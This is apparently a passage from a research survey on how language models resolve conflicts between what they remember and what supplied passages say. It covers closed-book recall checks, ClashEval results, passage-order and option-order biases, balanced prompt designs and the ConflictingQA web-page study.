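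Strong models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 95% to 98% of the facts but could not directly recall 26% to 34% of them. When the models reasoned before answering, this failure rate fell to 11% or 12%. Obscure facts were the hardest to recall. Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 94.5% of the facts from the least-visited pages, but without reasoning it recalled only 63.3% of those. The article text may have helped the models infer some answers, although the researchers tried to exclude facts that a reader could guess from it.

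These results make it harder to identify the questions a model "does not know". A correct passage may remind the model of a fact rather than teach it, so its acceptance of the passage may still depend on memory. The closed-book and conflict tests should also use the same reasoning setting and answer format. Otherwise, a model could fail the closed-book test because it had no chance to reason, then recall the answer in the conflict test without help from the passage.

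Pham Van and Tran found further evidence of hidden knowledge on GRACE. They edited the context supplied with each question to remove a fact needed for the answer, then had the model write down what it knew about the people and things mentioned. Even when the model had answered a question wrongly with no context, its notes contained the missing fact 37.8% of the time.

*Hidden Commitment* (2026) describes its closed-book check as "a recall proxy, not proof of absent knowledge". On 1,386 questions from FaithEval, a small model gave the correct answer to 175, the misleading answer to 34, an ambiguous reply to 46 and neither answer to the other 1,131. The 34 misleading answers matter because a model that already believes the false answer will repeat it even if the passage has no effect.

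### Stronger checks

Asking a model each question many times, in different words, shows whether its answer from memory is stable. *KScope* (Xiao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used 20 rewordings and 100 replies per question, and sorted the model's knowledge into five groups: consistently correct, consistently wrong, divided between answers that include the right one, divided between wrong answers, or absent.

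They used a series of statistical tests to assign the groups. If significantly more than half of the replies were invalid, or if the valid ones looked like uniform guessing, they classed the knowledge as absent. Otherwise, they discarded the less likely answers until two remained and tested whether one was significantly more common than the other. The model would count as consistently correct even if only 56 of 100 replies gave the right answer, while 34 gave one rival and 10 gave another. A conflict test that then asked the question once would often get a different answer even if the passage had no influence.

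Entropy, a common measure of uncertainty, summarizes how spread out the replies are. Its semantic version first groups replies with the same meaning, so "Paris" and "It is Paris" count as one answer. If p(k) is the share of replies in group k, then:

H = −Σₖ p(k) × log₂ p(k)

Ten identical answers give an entropy of 0, while eight for Argentina and two for Spain give 0.72. Entropy doesn't measure whether the answers are right, and a model with outdated knowledge may give the same wrong answer every time. It also doesn't show how the answers are divided. Xiao and colleagues point out that shares of 45%, 45% and 10%, where the model has two equal favorites, give about the same entropy (1.37) as shares of 60%, 20% and 20%, where it has one clear favorite.

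Augenstein describes a study that used semantic entropy to measure disagreement within a model's memory. Passages changed answers about fixed facts more easily than answers about facts that change or are disputed. The researchers had expected the opposite, because they thought changing and disputed facts would be the least settled in the model's memory.

The probability a model assigns to its own answer takes less compute to obtain than repeated questioning, because it needs only one reply. Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *When to Trust Context*, checked how well this probability predicts the results of repeated questioning. They asked each question 32 times and called it "highly known" if at least 85% of the replies were right. Across five models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.7, more than 88% of the answers with a probability of at least 0.90 belonged to highly known questions.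 Above 0.95, the figure was more than 95%. Some of this agreement is automatic, because a model will usually repeat an answer to which it assigns a high probability, but it is informative that these answers were mostly right.

Researchers can also let the model abstain. In Xie and colleagues' closed-book test, ChatGPT answered "Unknown" to 11.0% of the PopQA questions, and the researchers discarded those questions. GPT-4 answered "Unknown" to only 0.5%, though it got 48.7% wrong, so abstention filtered out a much smaller share of the questions it couldn't answer correctly.

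When Xie and colleagues gave each model the text it had written to support its answer, the model changed that answer in 0.7% to 16.6% of cases, across eight models and two sets of questions. This check identifies answers that the model abandons at once, but it is a weak test of knowledge, because a model that had guessed and then invented reasons could pass by copying the answer from its own text.

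Sun and colleagues tested recognition instead of recall. They showed the model each of two candidate answers separately, asked whether it was correct, and kept the question if the model accepted only one. This can find knowledge that the model doesn't produce on its own. But a model that replied "yes" or "no" at random would pass half the time, so this check also needs to be repeated.

### Removing prior knowledge altogether

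The closed-book check is unnecessary for questions about invented people and companies, like those in *Whose Facts Win?*, because the model cannot have learned the answers. These questions can show which sources a model favors, but not whether it abandons facts it has learned.

Another approach is to train a model that knows very little, as *Knowledgeless Language Models* (2026) does by using anonymized text. On LAMA, a test of factual recall, a 3-billion-parameter Llama model trained this way answered 3.8% of the questions correctly, compared with 40.3% for one trained on ordinary text. Comparing the two models on the same passages would help show what prior knowledge contributes, though training on anonymized text may have changed other abilities too.

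When the training data are public, researchers can search them for the answers to test questions. *NanoKnow* (2026) does this for small open models with 0.6 to 2.2 billion weights, separating questions whose answers appear in the training text from those whose answers don't. This can rule out direct memorization of an absent fact, but finding a fact in the text does not prove that the model learned it. Nobody outside the companies that make them can run this check on most commercial models.

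### ClashEval

Many single-passage tests include only questions that the model answers correctly beforehand. *ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) also tests whether models correct their own mistakes when given a correct document. The paper describes 1,294 questions on drug doses, news, dates, sports records, names and places, although its counts for the six subjects add up to 1,278.

They took a document containing each answer and changed the answer by varying amounts. They multiplied numbers by ten factors from 0.1 to 10 and moved years by up to a century in either direction. For names and cities, they made a slight, a significant and a comical change. Bob Green, for instance, became Rob Greene, Bilgorn Grevalle or Blob Lawnface.

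One question is about the maximum daily dose of olanzapine for agitation, which the document gives as 30 mg. GPT-4o answered 20 mg without the document and 30 mg after reading it. When the document gave 45 mg instead, GPT-4o repeated that, but when it gave 300 mg, GPT-4o went back to 20 mg. It rejected the extreme error but still answered incorrectly because its original belief was wrong too.

These are the results for the six models, all from 2024 or earlier:

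| Model | Memory right, document false: kept memory | Memory right, document false: adopted document | Memory wrong, document right: kept memory | Memory wrong, document right: adopted document |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 58.5% | 31.3% | 4.2% | 90.1% |
| Claude Sonnet | 43.6% | 40.1% | 5.1% | 88.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 38.8% | 49.0% | 7.4% | 86.0% |
| GPT-4o | 32.7% | 60.8% | 4.1% | 90.3% |
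| GPT-3.5 | 23.7% | 62.6% | 5.7% | 84.1% |
| Llama-3-8B | 20.8% | 52.9% | 4.1% | 79.3% |

The remaining answers matched neither source. Every model accepted correct documents more often than false ones, by 59 percentage points for Claude Opus, 30 for GPT-4o and 22 for GPT-3.5. A model that ignored every document, or copied every one, would have shown no difference. Models rarely kept a wrong answer when the document was right, so nearly all the variation between them comes from how they handled false documents.

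The text of the paper gives Claude Opus a context bias (adopting a false document over a right memory) of 15.7% and a prior bias (keeping a wrong memory over a right document) of 2.1%. Both are half the figures in the table above, which come from the same paper, because the denominators differ. Claude Opus adopts the false document in 31.3% of the cases with a false document and keeps its wrong memory in 4.2% of the cases with a right document. If the two kinds of case are equally common, these are 15.7% and 2.1% of all cases. The paper's accuracy figure for Claude Opus, 74.3%, fits this explanation because it is the average of 58.5% and 90.1%. The same halving accounts for the differences for all six models.

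Wu and colleagues define each bias within its own kind of case, which matches the larger figures better. Their formula, read literally, counts every wrong answer, including those that match neither source, and would give Claude Opus a context bias of 41.5%. Their abstract also uses the smaller denominator when it reports that models override correct knowledge "over 60% of the time", which matches GPT-4o's 60.8%. Comparing that figure with Claude Opus's 15.7%, which uses the larger denominator, would make GPT-4o seem almost four times as easy to mislead. With the smaller denominator for both, the figures are 60.8% and 31.3%, so GPT-4o was about twice as easy to mislead.

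Models followed documents less often when they were more confident in their answers from memory. For each rise of 10 percentage points in the probability of the memory answer, the share of answers that followed the document fell by 1 to 4.5 points, depending on the subject. Even if that trend held across the whole scale, going from zero to full confidence would lower the share by only 10 to 45 points. Larger distortions also made models less likely to follow the document.

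A simple correction used this link by converting the probabilities of the model's answers with and without the document into percentiles, then keeping the answer that ranked higher. GPT-4o's average accuracy across the two kinds of case rose from 61.5% to 75.4%. When its memory was right and the document was false, it adopted the document's answer about 21% of the time, down from 61%. But when its memory was wrong and the document was right, it kept its own answer 17% of the time, up from 4%.

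Zhou and colleagues reran part of ClashEval in 2025. As the dates in the altered passages moved further from the truth, models soon stopped following them on questions they knew well. On questions they rarely or never answered correctly, they still followed the passage more than 70% of the time, even when the error was blatant. One altered passage put a past census in the year 2106, which a reader could reject without knowing the right date.

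### Comparing models that know different things

Closed-book filters usually give each model its own set of questions. In Xie and colleagues' test, GPT-4's set of PopQA questions was about two and a half times the size of Vicuna-33B's. A model that has learned more facts will often have more obscure ones in its set, and models tend to change their answers about those more readily when shown contradicting text.

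Suppose two models are given false passages. Both keep 80% of their correct answers about famous subjects and 40% of those about obscure ones, and otherwise follow the passage.

| | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Famous facts known | 200 | 240 |
| Obscure facts known | 20 | 240 |
| Right answers kept | 160 + 8 = 168 | 192 + 96 = 288 |
| M_R on its own known set | 168/220 = 0.76 | 288/480 = 0.60 |

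The larger model seems easier to mislead only because it knows more obscure facts. If it knows everything the smaller one knows, both models have an M_R of 0.76 on the 220 questions whose answers they both know.

A shared set removes this distortion but introduces others. The weakest model largely determines which questions remain, so the set favors famous facts and provides little evidence about obscure ones, where misinformation may do more harm. Adding another model can remove questions and so change every model's score. If researchers instead test a new model on the old set without filtering again, some of its wrong answers will reflect ignorance, whereas the original models have already passed the closed-book check on every question.

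Two models can also answer the same question correctly with very different confidence. Matching on confidence addresses this by comparing only answers in the same probability range, for instance those to which each model gives a probability between 0.8 and 0.9. *When RAG Fails to Equalize* comes close to combining the two methods. It gives six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, the same questions, sorts the questions into bins by a probability estimated for each model, and compares accuracy within the bins.

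However, the probabilities must mean the same thing for each model, and in ClashEval they did not. Llama-3-8B gave its closed-book answers an average probability of 0.73 and got 22.8% right, while GPT-4o gave its answers an average of 0.68 and got 46.7% right. At the same stated probability, an answer from Llama-3-8B was therefore probably much less likely to be correct than one from GPT-4o. The share of right answers over many repetitions is a better basis for matching because researchers can measure it the same way for every model.

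Neither method is necessary for every purpose. Someone choosing a search assistant may care only about how much false passages reduce accuracy, including on obscure facts. They can compare each model's accuracy with false passages to its closed-book accuracy on the full set. In Zhou and colleagues' test, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Haiku 3.5 would have scored almost the same from memory alone, 47.7% and 48.0%. With false passages, Sonnet scored 43.0% and Haiku 16.3%. Differences in how much the two models knew cannot explain that gap.

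### What makes a model answer from memory

In a study reported in September 2026, Fouilhé and colleagues examined what determines whether models follow their memory or the prompt. They tested 31 open models, with up to 32 billion weights, on six kinds of fact. The tests included 47,299 prompts about national capitals.

Larger models gave their memory answers more often (the rank correlation with size was 0.53). This does not show that they resist false statements better, because larger models also know more. Even without a false statement in the prompt, the smaller Pythia models and GPT-2 did not name the author of any of the books. When the prompt did contain a false statement about a book, they therefore failed to give memory answers because they didn't know the answers, not because they preferred the prompt.

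The correlations for each kind of fact suggest that knowledge explains much of the size effect. For capitals and official languages, which all but the smallest models recalled well, the correlations with size were 0.48 and 0.43. For the other four kinds of fact, where recall improved more with size, they were between 0.77 and 0.81. Calculating the rate only over facts that each model could recall would separate the effects of knowledge and size more directly.

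Other influences varied by model:

| Change | Effect |
|---|---|
| More common country names | More memory answers in 17 of the 31 models, but no trend in Qwen3-32B |
| Further training after the base model | 12.7 points fewer memory answers in Qwen3, 20.9 points more in the Ministral-3 Instruct models |
| A fluent passage instead of one false sentence | More answers from the prompt in every model, with a median rise of 19 points |
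| A paragraph about plant cells between the false statement and the question | Answers from the prompt rose from 29% to 93% in Pythia-2.8B, but fell by 38.8 points in a Ministral-3 base model |
| Repeating the false statement once | 85% to 97% of answers from the prompt in the Pythia models |

The effects of further training are uncertain because every model received plain text to continue, without the conversation format that chat models normally see.

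The wording of the question had the largest effect. The "Of course" opening raised Qwen3-32B's memory answers from 2.1% to 95.2%, and the effect was similar in Qwen3-14B. (The paper's abstract gives the largest such change as 80 points, but its results give 95.) Calderon and colleagues found no significant effect of wording on closed-book answers, though they compared only natural rewordings of full questions. A model's memory answer may therefore seem stable in the closed-book test, yet the model may respond very differently to two wordings once a false statement is present. Researchers need to vary the wording in both tests.

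### Using prior knowledge to settle a conflict

Once researchers know how reliable a model's memory is, they can use that information to decide between the memory answer and the passage. In *Don't Pick a Winner* (October 2026), Pham Van and Tran derive what such a decision requires. Let ρ_c be the share of conflicts in which the context is right, ρ_m the share in which memory is right, and E the available evidence. Then:

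P(context right | E) / P(memory right | E) = (ρ_c / ρ_m) × P(E | context right) / P(E | memory right)

The first factor depends on where the system is used, including how reliable its search results are there. The second depends on evidence that favors one side. The size of the disagreement is not enough to tell which source is wrong, because it can be the same in either case.

AdaCAD, an earlier method, amplifies the context more when the context changes the model's predictions more. On GRACE questions with a wrong context, the average weight it put on the context for Llama-3.1-8B was 0.375 when the model's memory was right and 0.367 when it was not, a difference within the margin of error. In 267 cases where the memory was right and the context wrong, AdaCAD answered wrongly 69.7% of the time, compared with 19.9% for an ordinary prompt. However, it scored higher than any other method when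 the context was right.

Pham Van and Tran's own system uses a separate step to collect evidence about what the model remembers. The model first writes short notes on what it knows about the facts in the context, once normally and five times with random variation. A small trained program then gives each note a confidence score, based on several signals including whether the note recurs, since recurring notes are more likely to be true. Next, the model reports what the context supports, what its own knowledge supports, and a conclusion. A second trained program estimates the probability that each candidate answer is right.

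An operator can adjust these probabilities by stating π, the expected share of correct contexts. The system multiplies the odds of any answer from the context by the odds of π divided by the odds of π₀, where π₀ is the share of correct contexts in its training data, 0.25. Suppose such an answer starts with a probability of 0.5. If the operator expects 75% of contexts to be correct, the odds rise ninefold and the probability becomes 0.9. If the operator expects 10%, the odds fall to a third and the probability becomes 0.25. The system gives the most probable answer if its probability exceeds 0.5, and otherwise abstains.

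Writing the notes made both models much more accurate when the context was wrong. On questions it could answer from memory, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B was right in only 8.2% of cases without the notes, even though the prompt let it use its own knowledge, and in 67.0% with them. For Llama-3.1-8B, the figure rose from 12.0% to 32.2%.

On GRACE, the complete system scored 45.3 with the Qwen model, compared with 29.4 for the best rival. The researchers also varied the share of correct contexts. The system led the best rival by 25.7 points when one context in ten was correct and by 21.3 when half were, but the lead disappeared as nearly all the contexts became correct. The researchers picked the best rival for each mixture after seeing the scores, so the comparison does not depend on a poor choice of rival. They also set π to the true share each time, whereas an operator would have to estimate it, for instance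 by checking a sample of retrieved pages by hand.

The probabilities transferred poorly to new material. In a test on ClashEval with Llama-3.1-8B, the system gave its answers an average probability of 0.49, but only 18% were right. The system also needs a model with useful knowledge. On yes/no questions about housing law, the Qwen model's answers from memory were wrong 60% of the time, worse than chance. The system scored 2.0 there, while an ordinary prompt scored 11.4.

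## Effects of passage order and option order

A model's answer in a conflict test can depend on which passage comes first in the prompt (a passage-order effect) or on an answer option's position in the list or the letter beside it (an option-order effect). Averaging over different orders cancels both effects in the total but also hides them. In one 2023 test, Llama2-7B had an M_R of 58.4% when the passage order was random. Its M_R was 33.3% when the passage supporting its memory answer always came first, and 82.8% when that passage always came second.

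### Which passage comes first

Those figures come from Xie and colleagues, who reran their paired-passage test on four models with the order fixed. The table gives M_R for each order.

| Model | PopQA, memory passage first | PopQA, random order | PopQA, memory passage second | StrategyQA, memory passage first | StrategyQA, random order | StrategyQA, memory passage second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
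| ChatGPT | 46.7% | 43.0% | 40.1% | 59.5% | 50.1% | 42.2% |
| GPT-4 | 60.9% | 61.9% | 62.7% | 73.6% | 71.7% | 70.5% |
| PaLM2 | 38.6% | 56.8% | 72.2% | 43.6% | 55.3% | 76.9% |
| Llama2-7B | 33.3% | 58.4% | 82.8% | 84.0% | 84.5% | 86.2% |

Testing both fixed orders separates the effect of memory from the effect of position. With only one order, a researcher could have concluded that Llama2-7B usually rejects its memory answer on PopQA, or that it usually keeps it. Llama2-7B chose the later passage's answer 66.7% of the time in one order and 82.8% in the other, or about 75% on average. It chose its memory answer only 58% of the time on average, so position affected its choices more than memory did. For GPT-4, the averages were 51% for the later passage and 62% for memory. ChatGPT slightly favored the first passage.

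The size of the effect can vary across datasets for the same model. Llama2-7B's M_R moved by nearly 50 points on PopQA and by about two on StrategyQA.

GPT-4's M_R on PopQA moved only from 60.9% to 62.7% between the two orders, but its individual answers may have changed more than that. These averages are consistent with GPT-4 switching answers on anywhere from about 2% to about 76% of the questions. The share is lower the more often GPT-4 kept its memory answer on the same questions in both orders.

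In *When Evidence Conflicts*, Han, Lan and Kilicoglu (2026) tested six open models on 920 yes/no health questions. Each question was paired with one web page that supported the correct answer and one that contradicted it. Without the pages, the models averaged 82.4% accuracy. With both pages, they averaged 82.5% when the correct page came first and 71.4% when the false one did. Reversing the order of the pages changed between 11.4% and 25.2% of the answers, depending on the model.

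A small difference in accuracy can hide many changed answers. Qwen3.5-9B scored 83.6% when the correct page came first and 81.5% when the false page did, a gap of 2.1 points, but it must have changed at least 11.4% of its answers between the two orders. That minimum was the lowest for any model. Because the questions were yes/no, each change turned a right answer into a wrong one or the reverse. The model therefore got at least 6.7% of the questions right only when the correct page came first, and at least 4.6% right only when the false page came first.

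Models can look less sensitive to passage order in tests where the passages don't conflict. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, placed one document containing the answer among 19 others and tested it in five positions. Qwen3-8B's accuracy on English questions varied by 3.5 points. In the health test, where the other page argued for the opposite answer, its accuracy varied by 15.2 points. The tasks differ in other ways too, but finding a document is probably easier than choosing between two that disagree.

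The direction of the effect also varies. The six health models did better with the correct page first. In *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (2026), Llama-3.1-70B was 3.5% more likely to keep the answer it gave from memory when the passage confirming it came first. In *When Text and Numbers Disagree*, models generally did better when the most recent source came later in the prompt, though order barely affected the Gemma models. *MillStone* (2025) summarizes ConflictBank as finding that larger models favor later evidence. Researchers therefore can't correct for order by assuming that models favor the first passage.

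### Order with more than two passages

*Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts* used its Shapley-based shares to measure how much each passage contributed to a summary, and found that all seven models it studied gave earlier passages more weight. On questions about different people with the same name, the first passage's share was 69.0% for Llama-3.1-8B. These questions came with about three passages each, so equal shares would be about 34%. The first passage's share was 38.4% for passages that differ in level of detail and 35.0% for those that differ in viewpoint, where equal shares would be roughly 19% and 22%.

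The researchers then shuffled the passages. The first passage's share fell to 59.0% on the shared-name questions and rose to 47.4% on the viewpoint questions. If these shares refer to whichever passage came first after shuffling, then the bias is toward the first position, and the dataset's original order had exaggerated it on the shared-name questions and masked it on the viewpoint questions. The researchers conclude that reordering does not solve the problem. That is true within a single prompt, because some passage always comes first, but over many prompts shuffling gives each passage an equal chance of taking the favored position.

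The small model used to compute these shares also reads the passages in order, so part of the tilt could come from that model. The shares also come from summaries, where no passage is false. The evidence for misinformation is less direct. In gpt-oss-20b, activations for the combined prompt leaned toward the first passage in all six conflict types.

Igoe and colleagues measured how the order of results affects a model's stated probabilities. They placed one strong supporting result first, fourth, seventh or tenth among ten results and filled the other places with neutral ones. The table compares the model's belief when the supporting result came first with its average belief in the other three positions. The last column converts the difference into percentage points, assuming the stated probability would otherwise be 50%.

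| Model | Difference in decibans (95% interval) | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | −0.03 (−0.29 to 0.23) | −0.2 |
| Claude Opus 5 | −0.27 (−0.37 to −0.18) | −1.6 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, with reasoning | 0.20 (0.11 to 0.30) | 1.2 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, no reasoning | 0.69 (0.21 to 1.18) | 4.0 |
| Ibis0 classifier | 1.01 (0.82 to 1.22) | 5.8 |

These effects are small, and writing out reasoning lowered the figure by about 0.5 decibans in both pairs of models that allowed the comparison. But positive and negative differences on individual hypotheses cancel in such an average, as they do in accuracy. The neutral results also did not contradict the other evidence. When Igoe and colleagues paired a supporting result with an opposing one, they averaged over the two orders, so their figures do not show how much order matters in a direct conflict.

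### Where an option stands and which letter it has

In a multiple-choice test, a model may favor the option labeled B wherever it appears, or the second option whatever its letter. *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors* (2023) traced most of the bias in the models of that time to the letters. Models gave some letters a higher probability independently of the options' content. The effect of position was less consistent across models and tasks.

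GPT-3.5's wrong answers can depend on both an option's letter and its position. Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Can multiple-choice questions really be useful in detecting the abilities of LLMs?*, made D the right answer to every question, then moved option B, with its letter and text, ahead of option A. On 300 computer-generated arithmetic questions, B attracted 60% of the wrong answers in second place and 61% in first place, which suggests that the model favored the letter. On questions about maternity and infant care, the same move raised B's share from 33% to 83%, so position mattered there. Accuracy on the arithmetic questions did not change, although the wrong answers were distributed very differently.

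Most tests cannot distinguish a preference for a letter from a preference for a position, because each letter always appears in the same position. In *PageRecall* (2026), a question-answering system chose D, which was always the last option, for 22 of 50 questions. The researchers moved the option texts between fixed letters and took a majority vote, which changed two answers on a development set and raised accuracy from 85.4% to 90.2%. The vote reduces the effect of either preference but does not show which one the system had.

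When models write their own multiple-choice questions, they tend to put the right answer under particular letters. *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?* (2026) found that they put it first even more often when the options had no letters. Researchers who have a model write the options should therefore use a program to set the order.

Newer models are less sensitive to option order, with exceptions. Li and colleagues (2026) put the right answer to every question at A, then at B, C and D, and measured the gap between the best and worst accuracy. When models answered English questions directly, the gap was 15.3 points for Qwen3-1.7B, 8.1 for DeepSeek-V4 and 3.6 for GPT-5.2. Asking them to think step by step cut the gap to 5.1 points for Qwen3-1.7B and 1.5 for DeepSeek-V4 but left GPT-5.2's unchanged. On Chinese questions, GPT-5.2's gap was 20.8 points. DeepSeek-V3.2 became less sensitive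 in its thinking mode, in which it reasons at length before answering.

Even a modest bias toward one option letter can distort a preference score. Suppose a model picks A on 10% of the questions regardless of content and splits the rest evenly between the correct answer and the misinformation answer. Its TendCM is 0.10 if the correct answer is always A and −0.10 if the misinformation answer is always A.

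### A balanced design

The effects of passage order and option order can also be confounded. Schuster and colleagues presented every pair of tables in both orders, but the first table was always called "Table A" and its value was always option A, listed first. Swapping the tables therefore changed each table's position and name, along with its option's position and letter. This served their purpose of keeping a position bias from being mistaken for a source preference, but it could not show which of these cues led a model to favor A. In later checks, they replaced the option letters with numbers.

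A design for the World Cup question can keep these cues apart. The prompt contains the report of Spain's 2026 win and the 2023 profile of the Argentine team, each under the plain heading "Passage", so that neither shares a letter or number with an option. The five options appear in five layouts:

| Layout | 1st place | 2nd place | 3rd place | 4th place | 5th place |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A. Spain | B. Argentina | C. Brazil | D. Not sure | E. They disagree |
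| 2 | B. They disagree | C. Spain | D. Argentina | E. Brazil | A. Not sure |
| 3 | C. Not sure | D. They disagree | E. Spain | A. Argentina | B. Brazil |
| 4 | D. Brazil | E. Not sure | A. They disagree | B. Spain | C. Argentina |
| 5 | E. Argentina | A. Brazil | B. Not sure | C. They disagree | D. Spain |

Across the five layouts, every option appears once in each position and once with each letter, and every letter appears once in each position. Using each layout with both passage orders takes 2 × 5 = 10 prompts per question. A model that answers by content alone will choose each letter, and each position, in a fifth of its replies. A model that chooses A in 30% of its replies but each position in 20% favors the letter A.

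Rotating the options mostly preserves their relative order. Spain, the correct answer, comes before Argentina, the misinformation answer, in four of the five layouts, so a model that picks whichever of the two it reads first would seem to prefer the truth. Researchers can address this by swapping the correct and misinformation answers on half of the questions, which requires no extra prompts, or by also running every list in reverse, which doubles the number of prompts.

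| Design | Prompts per question |
|---|---|
| One random order | 1 |
| Both passage orders, one option layout | 2 |
| Both passage orders, five layouts | 10 |
| The same, with every list also reversed | 20 |
| Both passage orders, every order of the five options, letters always A to E | 240 |
| The same, with every arrangement of the letters | 28,800 |

The five-layout design needs 10,000 prompts for 1,000 questions. Standard errors should be clustered by question, since each question has ten replies. Letters out of alphabetical order may also confuse some models. Researchers who only want to cancel the option effects can keep the letters in order and rotate the option texts, which still takes ten prompts per question.

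### Swap consistency

Balancing gives a fair average, but very different models can share it. Swap consistency is the share of questions on which a model's choice stays the same when the passages change places. The comparison uses the content of the choice, such as "Spain", and keeps the option layout fixed. Here are four imaginary models that always choose either the correct or the misinformation answer:

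| What the model does | TendCM, correct passage first | TendCM, correct passage second | Balanced TendCM | Swap consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always follows the first passage | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0% |
| Always follows the last passage | −1 | 1 | 0 | 0% |
| Flips a coin | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| Is right on half the questions and misled on the other half, in either order | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100% |

All four models have a balanced TendCM of 0, but swap consistency distinguishes the one that picks at random, the ones that follow a position, and the one with settled answers. It does not measure correctness, since a model that always repeated the misinformation would also score 100%. In the health test, swap consistency ranged from 74.8% to 88.6%.

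Some measures of position bias can't distinguish random choices from choices determined by position. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) studies models that judge which of two replies is better, and measures bias as the distance between 50% and the share of verdicts for the first reply. Its values run from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Qwen3-8B. A judge that chose at random would score 0, but so would one that always chose the first reply on half of the questions and always chose the second on the rest.

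Swap consistency does not reveal the direction of a bias. *BayesJudge* (2026) sorts order-dependent verdicts by direction. Of Claude Haiku 4.5's 908 such verdicts, it chose the candidate shown second both times in 794 and the candidate shown first both times in one. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had 142, with 68 favoring the second position and 38 favoring the first.

Abstentions need separate counts. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) provides a scheme for judges that may answer "Equal", and it carries over to "unsure". For N questions, let C be the number on which the model takes the same side in both orders, T the number on which it abstains in both, U the number on which it abstains in only one, and B the number on which it switches sides. Then:

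- overall consistency = (C + T)/N
- share of questions with a stable side = C/N
- strict reversals = B/N
- all disagreements = (B + U)/N

If C is 60, T is 15, U is 15 and B is 10, overall consistency is 75%, but the model has a stable side on only 60% of the questions. A model that always abstained would have 100% overall consistency but no stable side on any question. When the same study forced four judges to choose, they reversed their verdicts on 24% to 53% of the pairs.

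Some reversals aren't caused by order. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) found that two judges' verdicts sometimes changed when the prompt was identical, even at temperature 0, which is meant to remove random variation. Researchers should therefore also repeat each prompt unchanged. A model that chooses between two passages at random will follow the same one 50% of the time, whether or not they are swapped. A model that always follows the first passage will follow the same one 100% of the time when the prompt is repeated and 0% of the time after a swap.

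The rate at which answers change after a swap must be compared with the rate at which two replies to the same prompt differ. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) defines a flip rate over many identical trials as one minus the share of the most common verdict. If ten trials give seven answers for Spain, two for Argentina and one "unsure", the flip rate is 30%, but two fresh replies drawn from those proportions would differ 46% of the time (1 − 0.7² − 0.2² − 0.1²). The right baseline is 46%, and using 30% would make ordinary variation look like an order effect.

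### Limits of randomizing, balancing and correction

Giving each question one random passage order requires only one reply per question, and the effect of order averages out over many questions. In a small test, chance can still put the correct passage first too often. With 100 questions, the share with the correct passage first typically differs from 50% by about five points. If a model's M_R depends on order as much as Llama2-7B's does on PopQA, that imbalance alone moves M_R by about 2.5 points. Researchers who record the order can report results for each order separately, but with one reply per question they cannot tell how many individual answers would have changed under the other order.

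Balancing the order removes the chance imbalance and shows how answers change with order, but it doesn't remove the model's bias. A user sees only one order, and search engines don't choose it at random. If the correct page came first 80% of the time, the six health models would average about 80% accuracy, compared with 77% when the order is balanced.

Balancing the order of the options also does not remove clues in the options themselves. In *Does Question Really Matter?*, Cao, Pan and colleagues (2026) gave 17 open models the options without the question. On a set of science questions, the models picked the right option 38.37% of the time, above the 25% expected from guessing, and shuffling the options only lowered this to 38.19%. The main cause seems to be that the models had seen the test items in training. When the researchers trained Llama-3-8B on some subjects of a Chinese exam set,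 its score without the questions rose from 33.3% to 62.9% on those subjects, but only from 32.0% to 34.4% on the others. They propose deleting items that models can answer without the question. In a conflict test, this could also delete the best-known facts and so change what the score measures.

Statistical correction is meant to remove letter bias from the model's probabilities. PriDe, the method in the 2023 study of option letters, estimates how much a model favors each letter and separates this preference from the model's response to the content. Suppose a model gives A 0.7 and B 0.3 when the content favors neither, and A 0.6 and B 0.4 on a particular question. Dividing each letter's probability on the question by its probability when the content favors neither, then rescaling, gives A 0.39 and B 0.61, so the corrected answer is B. This works only if the preference for a letter is about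 the same on every question. It also requires access to the probabilities and doesn't correct for passage order.

To reduce the effect of passage order, *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts* proposes shifting the model's activations, as it answers, toward the average of the activations that each passage produces alone. With this method, accuracy on misinformation rose from 27.5% to 35.4% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 51.8% to 56.0% for gpt-oss-20b. Comparing accuracy in each passage order with and without the method would show whether the gain came from a smaller order effect. The method requires access to a model's internals, so it can't be used with most commercial models.

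If a model always follows the first passage, its answers contain no information about which passage it would have chosen based on content, so no correction of the final answers can recover that choice.

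## Naturally occurring conflicts and deployed systems

Researchers wrote or edited most of the passages in the controlled tests, so each one clearly supports an answer. Search results are messier, and in one 2024 collection, about half of the passages took no clear position on the claim or gave too little information to settle it. Commercial products also add hidden instructions and search tools, which can change an answer even when the model's name stays the same. Some findings from passages written for tests also hold for real pages, but a controlled test covers only some of the ways a search assistant can fail.

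### Web pages on disputed questions

*What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?* (Wan, Wallace and Klein, 2024) introduces ConflictingQA, a dataset built from real web pages. GPT-4 wrote yes/no questions on disputed subjects, such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer. The researchers searched Google for both answers and kept the most relevant paragraph-length extract from each page. Two models labeled each page's position, and the researchers dropped pages where the labels differed. For Llama 2 Chat, this left 238 questions and 2,208 extracts.

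The tested model read one extract supporting "yes" and one supporting "no", and was told to use only the supplied text. An extract's win rate is the share of its pairings in which the model gave the answer that the extract supported. Each extract in the analysis was paired with at least five opposing extracts, in both orders.

ConflictingQA doesn't provide correct answers, and some of its pages don't disagree but describe different things. For the question of whether coral snakes live in Africa, one page covers Old World species, which do live there, and another covers a species in the southern United States. Pages about the Florida panther's risk of extinction describe different periods. For the question of whether artificial sweeteners are safe for diabetics, one page warns about erythritol and another recommends xylitol. Win rates on this dataset therefore show which pages most affect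 a model's answers, but not whether the model prefers true pages.

Relevance mattered most, and for every model except GPT-4, extracts closer in meaning to the question won much more often. Editing the pages gave stronger evidence, as win rates rose substantially when the researchers added a first line stating that the text was about the question, followed by the question. Adding scientific references or making the style more objective or technical generally made no difference or lowered the win rate compared with adding "Thanks for reading!" at the end.

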